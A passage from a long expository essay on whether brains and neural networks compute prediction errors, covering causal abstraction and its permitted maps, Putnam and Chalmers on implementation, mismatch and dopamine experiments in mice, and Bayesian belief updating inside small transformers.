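Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers can test whether a network works this way by transplanting activity from one run into another. In one run the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct answer is "no". If the researchers replace the activity that supposedly represents whether the right pair matches with the activity from a run in which it does, the network should switch to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share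 of transplants that give the result the algorithm predicts. Clamping the correcting machine's error at 0.5 also works like a transplant, since the machine would have held that error after a head if its mean had been 0.5.

In trained networks, single neurons rarely correspond to single variables. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work that failed to find the picture-matching algorithm among groups of neurons in a trained network, but found it after rotating the space of a layer's activity, which means describing the same activity along new axes that are still at right angles. Suppose two neurons hold 0.39 and 0.21. Neither value is an error, but half their sum, 0.30, could be the error of the correcting machine, and half their difference, 0.09, could be its gain. Adding 0.2 to both neurons raises the error to 0.5 and leaves the gain unchanged.

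If an analyst may rotate the axes, we also have to specify what else the map may do. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. Most of the dispute over whether error signals are real then becomes a dispute over which maps to permit.

### Whether a rock computes

Philosophers met the same difficulty before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. The mathematical theory of computation doesn't settle when a physical system implements a computation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules.

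A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 has its own set of states. If A stands for all the states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for those in the other minutes, then the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.

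Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation also depends on what would have happened. If the rock had reached one of its "A" states under slightly different conditions, nothing guarantees that a "B" state would have followed. He also found this reply weaker than it looks, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it passes the stricter test for every automaton without inputs. If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the system must also behave correctly and keep a record of its inputs. But a device that always outputs zero, once given an input record and a dial, still implements a complicated program that tests for prime numbers and outputs zero either way.

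On this definition, if a state is only a label, the counting machine runs the correcting machine's program even without the record. An analyst can translate "7 heads, 3 tails" as "mean 0.7, total 10", and "8 heads, 3 tails" as "mean 0.727, total 11". Every transition then matches for every sequence of flips, including flips that never happened.

Chalmers's remedy was the combinatorial state automaton, in which a state is a list of components, each located in its own region of the physical system. The transitions must be correct for every combination of components. When the correcting machine's mean is 0.7, its error is normally either 0.3 or −0.7. Under Chalmers's requirement, a mean of 0.7 combined with an error of 0.5 must also lead to the right next state, and the clamp tests whether it does.

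Chalmers admits that some false implementations remain. A system could falsely qualify if every component recorded the entire previous state, but with three components it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move a variable's contents around in memory. He grants that descriptions are relative to an observer in a weak sense, since most systems implement several automata and an observer may choose which to describe, but whether a given description is accurate is an objective question.

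Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes the use of conditionals about what would have happened as a test, because over a limited period any open system can match the states that a program actually passes through. The objection is serious if the question is whether a mind exists during that period. It matters less for error signals, because the claim that an update depends on a variable is itself a claim about what would happen if the variable were different.

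### Maps that do the machine's work

A third machine shows how the permitted maps decide the answer. The averaging machine stores a mean of 0.7 and a total of 10, as the correcting machine does, but it has no comparator. It multiplies the mean by 10/11 and the result by 1/11, and adds the products. To give any of the three machines an "error" of 0.5 after a head, an analyst has to do the following:

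| Machine | Where the map finds the error | Physical change that sets it to 0.5 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | in the comparator's output | change that output | 0.745 |
| Averaging | in the gap between the stored result and the mean | set the stored result to 1.2 | 0.745 |
| Counting | in a formula that divides and subtracts the stored numbers | add 1.2 heads and take away 0.2 tails | 0.745 |

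With a flexible enough map, all three machines implement the error form and respond correctly to the clamp. The averaging machine needs only a linear map, one that adds and subtracts multiples of the stored values. A rotation is not enough, because the axes for "mean" and "result minus mean" are not at right angles. If one rotated axis measures the difference, the other measures the sum, so raising the difference to 0.5 lowers the mean to 0.6, and the machine gives 0.645. The counting machine needs a nonlinear map, which performs the division and subtraction that the machine never carries out.

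Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a network solves a task, an unrestricted map can align it perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes a countable set of inputs, layers that keep different inputs distinct and can produce every possible output, and enough room in the network to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. Because the activity in each layer identifies the input, the map can in effect recover the input, compute the values of the algorithm's variables and write them into its own coordinates. Running the map backwards then selects activity that leads to the required output.

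In one set of experiments, they also trained such maps on a small network that learned to match pairs, as in the picture task. With linear maps, the network's agreement with the expected algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are in earlier layers. With a flexible nonlinear map, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on the untrained network, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80 per cent.

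The other experiments used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size whose weights were still random, although these models can't do the task. They also aligned it, less closely, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In these cases the knowledge of the task must have come from the map.

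A further experiment makes this result less damaging. When the test sentences contained names that were absent from the data used to fit the map, accuracy collapsed, so at least part of the map's success had come from memorising names. Sutter and colleagues compare the perfect map in their theorem to an extreme case of overfitting, and their proof does not show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

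### Several explanations of one network

Even with simple maps, a network may fit more than one account of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example, which has two hidden layers of three units each, computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

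They first searched from the network, deleting units and connections and keeping every subnetwork that still gave all the right answers. They found 85 such circuits, and could interpret the units of each as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then searched from the algorithms, taking two candidates and looking for groups of neurons that passed every transplant test. They found 159 minimal mappings, including perfect ones for both algorithms. When they repeated the search on other small networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. Larger networks had many more explanations, while networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer.

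The circuit counts are weaker evidence against a unique mechanism than the mappings are, because a subnetwork that can do the task on its own may not be the part that does it in the intact network. The mappings are harder to dismiss because they rest on interventions, but the network may contain and use both sets of intermediate values.

Work on larger models has given mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs and found circuits with different structures that did the same job, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst makes and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined a language model's answers to questions, testing every subset of the neuron groups an analyst would report. Alternative circuits were common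 when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The lack of a unique explanation is less of a problem for error signals than it may seem, because the claim that some variable in a system passes the four tests can be true even if several variables do. He and colleagues certified claims of this form, such as that some set of at most two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carries the answer. Of the 223 claims they audited in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, 220 passed, most with roughly the amount of work they had predicted. The claim that a system has no error signal is much harder to establish, because it covers every part of the system and every permitted map.

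### What restrictions on the map rescue

Restricting the map makes causal abstraction informative again, although each restriction has drawbacks. In Sutter and colleagues' largest language model, linear maps came close to full agreement only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Linear maps can therefore distinguish a model that has learned an algorithm from one that hasn't, which the most flexible maps could not do. They do so imperfectly, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

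*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also mislead by combining causally unrelated features into one that behaves like the variable the analyst is looking for. In one case, a map more flexible than a rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter maps can instead miss a variable that is there. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position, which no linear map can separate.

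An analyst can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If an equally good "error signal" turns up there, it comes from the map. Another check is to test the map on predictions and inputs that were not used to fit it. This exposes a map that has memorised its examples, but it would not exclude the map for the counting machine, whose algebra holds for every mean and every total. That map is excluded if interventions may use only values that the machine can reach in ordinary operation, because no flip yields 1.2 heads and −0.2 tails. The same rule excludes the averaging machine but allows the correcting machine, whose comparator regularly holds 0.5.

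The choice-of-description view is still partly right. Someone has to decide which maps and interventions count, because the physics of the system doesn't determine that. Two engineers with a complete wiring diagram of the averaging machine could disagree about whether it corrects errors if one allowed any linear map and the other allowed only rotations. As Cao's argument about labels implies, they could also give the comparator's output in the correcting machine different names. But they would have to agree that this output passes the four tests, because it passes them even under the strictest map, in which every variable is a separate part of the machine. It would still pass under looser rules, though other systems might then count as containing error signals too.

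## The search for error signals in the brain

To clamp a machine's prediction, an experimenter must know where the machine stores it. Neuroscientists seldom know where a brain stores its predictions, so most have looked instead for activity that changes with an animal's expectations while its sensory input stays the same, which is weaker evidence. Even these experiments are hard to design, because whatever changes an animal's expectations usually also changes what it sees or does.

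### Surprising stimuli

Much of the evidence comes from presenting people or animals with unexpected stimuli. The review *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* (Walsh, McGovern, Clark and colleagues, 2020) found that most experiments had tested a single claim, that an error response shrinks as the stimulus becomes more expected. The brain also responds when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and in the primary visual cortex (V1) this omission response is specific to the place and features of the missing stimulus. Theories in which signals travel only forward from the eyes have trouble explaining this.

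The brain can respond when an expected stimulus is omitted. Error units have trouble explaining this omission response, because subtracting a prediction from no input gives a negative error, and firing rates can't be negative. Some researchers therefore attribute the response to the units that hold the expectation. If they are right, the response is evidence that the brain predicts, but not that it calculates errors.

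Repeated stimuli evoke weaker responses, which raises Cao's problem of telling expectation apart from fatigue. Summerfield and colleagues tried to separate the two by showing people repeated faces when they either did or did not expect a repetition. A region that responds to faces was much less active after the expected repetitions, and fatigue alone doesn't explain the difference. But brain scans pool the activity of many cells, and predictive coding often implies that expectation units and error units change in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the total should rise or fall.

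Schwiedrzik and Freiwald avoided the pooling problem by recording single cells in monkeys that had learned pairs of faces. Cells responded more strongly when the second face had the wrong identity or the wrong head position. The response to a wrong position soon faded, while the response to a wrong identity lasted, as if a higher region that recognises faces from any angle had cancelled the error in position. But Walsh and colleagues point out that the monkeys had not been trained on the first faces in the deviant pairs, so they may have had no prediction for the second face to violate.

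### The burst at stimulus onset

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire a strong burst when an image appears and then settle at a lower rate. Predictive coding explains this well, because the sensory error is largest before the estimate starts to change.

A small circuit shows how direct variable coding can produce the same burst. Suppose a neighbour inhibits a cell by half of the cell's activity one step earlier, and the cell's activity equals its input minus this inhibition. When a steady input of 12 arrives, the cell's activity is 12, then 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, before settling at 8. That final value could represent the strength of an edge in the image. The burst occurs because the inhibition arrives late, and no other region has to send a prediction.

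This is roughly what happens in the sampling network of Echeveste and colleagues, in which inhibition also dominates the early response. When they weakened the inhibitory connections, the burst grew stronger. A predictive coding theorist who saw only the recordings could interpret this as a higher gain on prediction errors. Echeveste and colleagues also doubt that predictive coding can explain how the frequency of cortical oscillations changes with contrast, or how a neuron's variability changes with the stimulus. Those features somewhat favour direct variable coding, but the burst is compatible with both theories. An experiment has to present the same stimulus against different predictions to be informative about errors.

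### Stopping the scene for a running mouse

An animal's own movement supplies a prediction that an experimenter can manipulate. When a mouse runs forward, the scene should flow backward past it at a matching speed. Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener used this in an experiment on V1 published in 2012. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* describes the standard version of the test. The mouse's running speed controls the movement of a virtual corridor, and at random moments the experimenter freezes the corridor for one second while the mouse is still running. For comparison, the experimenter later plays back the recorded scene, stops included, without linking it to the mouse's running.

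Some V1 cells responded strongly when the corridor froze in front of a running mouse, and less when a stationary mouse watched a playback of the same stop. Researchers came to classify a cell as a mismatch neuron if it becomes more active when the scene stops and responds at least twice as strongly when the mouse is running as when it is stationary. Studies have placed between 5 and 39 per cent of recorded cells in this class.

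Under the predictive interpretation, a mouse running at 20 centimetres per second predicts a flow of 20 and sees a flow of 0. This is a negative prediction error, because the input falls short of the prediction. A dedicated set of cells could signal such errors by firing more.

Jordan and Keller (2020), in *Opposing Influence of Top-down and Bottom-up Input on Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, looked for the subtraction by measuring the voltage inside individual cells. Most cells in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, responded to a mismatch between movement and visual flow. The voltage rose in some cells, bringing them closer to firing, and fell in others. Movement and visual flow pushed the voltage of these cells in opposite directions. In the deeper layers, Jordan and Keller found no sign of subtraction, and the two inputs seemed to add together.

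This comes much closer to the evidence that Cao asked for than surprise responses do, because it locates two opposing inputs on particular cells. A rival explanation is that a sudden stop might simply startle the mouse, but *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* found no measurable population response to it in the auditory cortex, and no significant change in pupil size or running speed. The voltage recordings do not show whether the difference between the inputs goes on to correct anything, such as an estimate of the mouse's speed.

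### Cells that respond to still pictures

Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, proposed an explanation of these signals that needs no prediction. V1 neurons differ in the speed of visual motion that excites them most, and running amplifies their responses. Suppose a cell fires 2 spikes per second for a moving pattern and 5 for a still one, and running doubles both rates. When the pattern stops, the cell's rate rises by 3 if the mouse is stationary and by 6 if it is running. The cell meets the definition of a mismatch neuron, although it simply responds more strongly to still patterns than to moving ones.

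To test this, Muzzu and Saleem showed ten mice striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions, regardless of what the mice were doing. In a random quarter of trials, the pattern stopped for one second. Of 1,019 recorded units, 615 responded reliably to the stop, 345 by firing more and 270 by firing less. The responses were larger when the mice were running. By the earlier definition, 13 per cent of the neurons were mismatch neurons, well within the range other laboratories had reported.

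Two further results fit the simpler explanation. The responses were similar for every direction of drift, whereas errors in a prediction based on running should have been largest for patterns that drifted from front to back, as the world does when a mouse runs. In a smaller test of 109 units, cells that became more active when the pattern stopped mostly responded best to still patterns, and cells that became less active mostly responded best to patterns faster than the one on the screen.

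The mice might still have expected a drifting pattern to keep drifting. Muzzu and Saleem found about the same share of responsive units in mice that had seen the patterns for 8 to 13 days (58 per cent) as in mice that had never seen them before (60 per cent). This is evidence against expectations that build up over days, but weaker evidence against expectations that form within a session, because on the recording day every mouse saw three quarters of the patterns drift without stopping.

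Muzzu and Saleem did not claim that true mismatch neurons don't exist. They proposed a stricter comparison, between a stop that occurs while the mouse's running controls the scene and an identical stop during playback while the mouse is also running. The following numbers are invented to show what it separates:

| Condition | Extra activity at the stop | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Playback, mouse still | 4 | response to a still picture |
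| Playback, mouse running | 8 | the same response, amplified by running |
| Scene controlled by running | 12 | the amplified response and a violated prediction |

The earlier definition attributes the full 8-unit difference between 12 and 4 to mismatch, while the stricter comparison attributes only 4 units to it.

Keller and three co-workers replied in 2023 by making this comparison on data from two earlier studies, and Muzzu and Saleem discuss the results in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023). One group of mice grew up in the dark, apart from six two-hour sessions in a virtual world that their running controlled. These mice responded most strongly when the controlled scene stopped, less when a playback stopped while they were running, and least when a playback stopped while they were still. Muzzu and Saleem call this a convincing demonstration of mismatch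 responses in the population as a whole. A second group also grew up in the dark, but their running did not affect the virtual world they saw. These mice responded about equally when the controlled scene stopped and when a playback stopped while they were running.

The comparison between the groups is the best evidence that some of the response depends on a learned link between movement and vision. It also shows that the earlier definition was too loose, since the second group would have met it without learning the link. Muzzu and Saleem still object that the reply did not test individual cells in this way, and that nobody knows how common true mismatch neurons are in mice raised normally.

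But their stricter comparison may discard some genuine error signals. A running mouse watching a playback may predict a flow of 20 and see a flow of 5, an error of 15. If the flow then stops, the error rises only to 20, whereas it rises from 0 to 20 when the mouse's running controls the flow. Error neurons should therefore respond somewhat to stops during playback, and so should cells that respond to still pictures and are more active during running.

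Studies of the circuit also give mixed evidence. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* simulated V1 with no input from higher regions. When a visual flow began, about 63 per cent of the 20,451 excitatory cells in the deep layers became more excited and 0.3 per cent became less excited, while the average effect in layer 2/3 was close to zero. So part of the contrast between layers that Jordan and Keller found could come from local wiring and visual input alone. But *Experience shapes chandelier cell function and structure in the visual cortex* found that the main excitatory cells in layer 2/3 fall into two groups, and that the group with weaker responses to pictures responded more strongly both to mismatch and to the start of running. A preference for still pictures is a less natural explanation for the mismatch responses of such cells.

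The same dispute has arisen in human studies. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) ran the test on people who could move around in virtual reality, and measured electrical activity at the back of the head. A reviewer of a version titled *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses in occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* wrote that a claim about prediction errors needs controls for the actions and for the visual events. The reviewer also thought a matching visual-only condition had produced about the same response, 4 or 5 microvolts, though with few participants.

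### Teleporting toward a reward

The best-known candidate for an error signal in the brain concerns reward. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward or sees a cue that predicts one, and fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive. This resembles the error in temporal-difference learning, a machine-learning method that estimates the future reward to expect in each situation, which is called the situation's value. The error at each moment is

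δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward received, V is the value, and γ is a number just below one that discounts later rewards. When no reward arrives, the error is approximately the change in value.

In some experiments, however, dopamine in the striatum, a region that dopamine neurons supply, rises slowly over several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Berke argues that dopamine also conveys value itself, as a source of motivation, and that receptors on the nerve endings control this release independently of the cells' firing. The slow rise could reflect either value or prediction error, because value increases as the reward gets closer, and the change in value, which the error tracks, also increases if value rises more steeply near the goal.

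Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, which the journal *Cell* published in 2020, separated the two hypotheses with virtual reality. Mice watched a scene move along a track toward a place where they received a drop of water. On some trials the scene jumped forward, froze, or moved at a different speed. To see what each hypothesis predicts, suppose five places along the track have values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and take γ as 1 for simplicity:

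| Event | Value at each step | Change in value at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Jump from the second place to the last | 1, 2, 16 | 1, 14 |
| Pause at the fourth place | 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 0, 0, 8 |
| Double speed | 1, 4, 16 | 3, 12 |

A value signal should end at 16 in every case. An error signal should spike at the jump, drop to zero during the pause and climb higher at double speed.

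The recordings matched the error hypothesis. Kim and colleagues measured calcium, which rises when nerve fibres are active, in the dopamine fibres of the striatum. A long and a short jump both ended 70 units along a 100-unit track, where the value should be the same. The signal's peak was 2.25 times as high after the long jump as during the ordinary approach, and 1.35 times as high after the short jump. During a pause the signal fell to baseline, and it spiked when the scene started moving again. In 9 of 11 mice, the responses differed from the value hypothesis in the way the error hypothesis implies. Doubling the speed of the scene raised the signal, and halving the speed lowered it.

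The design is strong because it varies the prediction separately from the reward. When an unexpected drop of water triggers a burst, the burst might be a response to the water. At the moment of a jump the mouse receives nothing, so r is zero, but the reward it can expect changes. The abrupt change of scene might also cause a response, but Kim and colleagues moved mice forward by the same distance from three starting points and found larger responses nearer the goal. A reaction to sudden movement would not obviously grow in this way, and it can't explain the effect of speed, which occurred without any jumps.

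The pause is weaker evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a mouse that decides the trial is over may also lower its estimate of the value. The slow rise is a puzzle for the error hypothesis. A learner with exactly correct values should have no errors on a predictable approach, since γ × V(next) would equal V(now) at each step. Mikhael and co-workers reply that even an unbiased learner will have rising errors if it gets sensory feedback about its position. Their account also predicted a "bump" in dopamine that nobody had observed, which they then found in mice.

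Later work complicates the idea of a single reward error. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine in different parts of the rat striatum signals errors in predictions over different time spans, with the shortest in the dorsolateral part. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) accept that dopamine firing can resemble reward errors but argue that some predictions of temporal-difference learning conflict with experiments. They propose a different learning rule.

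Even so, the evidence for an error signal is stronger for dopamine than for the visual cortex, because the dopamine signal tracked changes in the prediction under several manipulations, roughly in proportion. That evidence supports an error signal for learning about reward. Temporal-difference learning needs no prior or posterior, and its gain is often a fixed learning rate, so the result does little to show whether the brain updates its beliefs about the world by computing and correcting an error.

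### What researchers agree on and what they plan to test

Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, more than fifty researchers in all, wrote the review *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* for the OpenScope programme. They report agreement that input from higher regions and inhibitory cells shapes mismatch responses in sensory cortex. They find conflicts over what each cortical layer does in vision, hearing and the other senses, and over whether the hierarchy of regions works the same way in different species. It is also unsettled where the brain would calculate an error. Some theories place the calculation in dedicated error neurons, and others place it in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. If it happens in the dendrites, one cell could represent an error in a branch and an estimate in its firing.

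Walsh and colleagues note that experimenters have mostly tested predictive coding against older, purely forward models, and have paid much less attention to other message-passing schemes for Bayesian inference. An effect of expectation is evidence against a purely forward model, but population codes and sampling networks can also account for it because they have priors.

There is also little evidence that the brain uses its supposed errors to update anything. Chao and colleagues recorded from the surface of monkeys' brains while playing tone sequences that broke a short pattern, a longer one, or both. They identified early activity in the auditory cortex as a low-level error and a later change in the prefrontal cortex as an update of the prediction. When a sequence broke both patterns, the size of the update was related to the error responses on the next trial. An error-correcting system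 should behave this way, but the labels "error" and "update" came from a model, and the experimenters did not change either signal directly.

In the October 2026 preprint *Distinct population dimensions separate sensory adaptation and expectation-related signals in visual cortex*, Kim, Vazquez and colleagues showed mice repeated and rare images while using light to suppress input to V1 from the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. Some V1 cells fired more for rare images and others fired less, so the changes almost cancelled in the average, but the pattern across cells was clear. One part of the pattern followed repetition. Another part placed repeated and rare images on opposite sides, as a signal of confirmed and violated expectations would, and only this part depended on the frontal input. This is good evidence that expectation has an effect separate from fatigue. But suppressing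 an input is a less precise intervention than setting a prediction to a chosen value and measuring the size of the resulting error.

The OpenScope researchers plan experiments in mice and primates that record from many cells during three kinds of surprise: a stimulus that breaks a temporal pattern, a scene that stops matching the animal's movement, and the omission of an expected stimulus. They will share the data so that other groups can test models on it. A general comparator would be more plausible if the same cells and mechanisms handled all three. Separate mechanisms would support several specialised explanations, some of which might not involve prediction.

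Their definition of a prediction error also includes its function, which is to revise the brain's current representation quickly and its internal model slowly. A further experiment could test this by keeping the movement signal that reaches layer 2/3 set to the wrong speed while the mouse and the scene move normally, then measuring how far the mouse misjudges the distance it has travelled. If the circuit corrects errors, the misjudgment should grow as the false speed gets further from the true one, and reverse when the false speed is too low instead of too high.

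## How transformers update beliefs from their context

Researchers can read and change every number inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, whereas they cannot yet set a mouse's prediction to a value they choose. When its weights are frozen, a transformer can store what it learns from a prompt only in its activity, the numbers it computes from the prompt's tokens. Researchers can therefore look in this activity for a step where the network compares its current prediction with the next token.

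### Learning as inference about a hidden concept

The Bayesian account of in-context learning goes back to Xie and colleagues. In their theory, a hidden Markov model generates each training document by moving at random between unobserved states and emitting tokens along the way. Each document has a hidden concept that sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the concept for short biographies, for instance, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a language model has to infer the concept from the opening sentences. The examples in a prompt are evidence about a concept in the same way.

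In a real biography, though, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German", so every join between two examples in a prompt is evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the right concept still becomes the most probable if the evidence inside each example outweighs the misleading evidence at the joins. Suppose each example is six times as probable under the biography concept as under a rival, and each join is half as probable. In the additive form, each example with its join then adds ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1, to the log-odds on biographies, so three examples multiply the odds by 27.

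They tested the theory on an artificial corpus of about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Networks trained on it were more accurate when the prompts contained more examples and when the examples were longer. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a four-layer transformer reached 60 per cent accuracy and a sixteen-layer one 85 per cent. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one token at a time, reached 96 per cent. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, and when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training data. Both failures fit the theory, since a learner that selects among known concepts can't select one that was absent from its training data.

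Xie and colleagues assume that the model matches its training distribution exactly, derive what it would then predict, and treat learning as a result of Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm". In Marr's terms, they describe what the model computes. Their account includes no step that compares a prediction with a token, but it doesn't describe any other algorithm either. The theory covers both transformers and LSTMs, which work very differently.

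A mathematical result in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) explains why the architecture matters so little at this level. During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. Bayesian predictions have the lowest average penalty. For example, if half the coins in the drawer land heads three times in four and the other half once in four, then after one head the Bayesian probability that the same coin lands heads again is 0.625. A model that predicts 0.625 has an average penalty of 0.66, while one that predicts 0.75 has an average penalty of 0.70. Training therefore pushes any sufficiently flexible network toward the Bayesian predictions, whether it tallies or corrects.

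### Belief states in the residual stream

To learn more about the steps, researchers had to look inside the transformer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tokens from simple hidden Markov models. For these sources, they could calculate the exact belief state, which is the posterior probability distribution over the source's hidden states given the tokens so far.

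One of Shai and colleagues' sources, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The points for all possible token sequences form a fractal. The transformer was trained only on the tokens and never received the hidden states. After training, they recorded its residual stream, the vector at each token position to which the layers add their outputs. Despite its name, the residual stream is not an error. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in this vector to the three true probabilities, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal.

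Several controls make it unlikely that the pattern is an artefact of the map. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training.

A second source emits two random bits and then a third that equals their exclusive or. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it helps determine the third. A good predictor must therefore distinguish beliefs that imply the same next token. The transformer did so, as distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer held the full pattern, which appeared only in all the layers combined.

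These results show that the network represents something close to a posterior. They don't show how it computes this, since both clerks also have an estimate. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not directly test" whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updating.

### How attention adds up the tokens

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied that question for Mess3, using a transformer small enough to analyze part by part. It has a single layer, in which an attention head gathers information from the current and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately.

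The main example has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15, a parameter called x. Each state emits its own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2. With no context, every state has probability 1/3. A single A token raises the probability of state A by 0.267, to 0.6, and lowers the other two to 0.2 each.

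An older token also gives less information about the current hidden state, because the state may have changed since. One step after an A token, the probability of state A is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.48. That step multiplies the probability's excess over 1/3 by 0.55, from 0.267 to 0.147. In general, the factor is 1 − 3x.

Exact inference would carry the whole belief forward from token to token, multiplying and renormalising at each step. An attention head can't do this, since it processes all positions in parallel and forms a weighted sum. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore worked out the closest thing to Bayesian updating that such a sum allows, in which each token contributes what it would imply on its own:

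belief ≈ Pr(state) + sum over tokens of [Pr(state | that token alone) − Pr(state)]

Here each probability refers to the hidden state at the current position, so older tokens contribute less. The trained network matched this formula closely. The vectors the attention head moved between positions fell into three clusters, one per token, pointing toward the corners of the triangle. Their weights were multiplied by about 0.55 for each step back, almost regardless of which tokens the sequence contained.

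The table below gives the formula's result and the exact posterior for some short sequences. Each triple lists the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Tokens so far | Sum from the formula | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| A A | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 |
| A A A | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 |
| A A B | 0.427, 0.486, 0.086 | 0.383, 0.463, 0.154 |

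The sum is exact at first but becomes overconfident. After a very long run of A tokens it would approach 0.93, while the exact belief levels off at 0.82. In the trained network, the activity after attention formed the fractal that the sum predicts. The MLP then stretched and compressed this shape until it closely resembled the fractal of exact beliefs.

The account also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is 0.5. At that value the hidden state changes at every step, so an A token one step back is evidence against state A now. The factor 1 − 3x becomes −0.5, so a token's influence reverses sign with each step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head should not be able to produce these reversals. Networks with one head did learn a distorted version of the belief geometry, and networks with two heads, whose vectors pointed in opposite directions, learned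 the right one. A theory that only redescribed the outputs probably could not have predicted this.

The fit was close when each state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range. This may be partly because the sum stops being a probability. If each state emitted its own token with a probability of 0.9, a long run of A tokens would push the sum for state A to about 1.6. The vectors the network used to represent the tokens at the first two positions also pointed in the opposite direction to the one predicted, which Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain.

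### Whether the difference is a prediction error

Each token contributes Pr(state | token) − Pr(state). This looks like an observation minus a prediction, except that the second term is always 1/3, the belief of an observer with no context, however much context the network has processed.

Suppose an A token arrives after two A tokens. The exact predicted probability of A was 0.42, so the prediction error is 0.58. If the A token arrives after two B tokens instead, the predicted probability was 0.29 and the error is 0.71. The attention head adds the same triple, (0.267, −0.133, −0.133), in both cases. It therefore fails the test of following the prediction, as does the machine that subtracts a fixed 0.5 from every coin flip. In one respect, the case for calling the head's output an error signal is even weaker, because the head doesn't carry out a subtraction. Training has stored one vector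 for each token in the weights, and the subtraction appears only in an analyst's explanation of where the vector came from.

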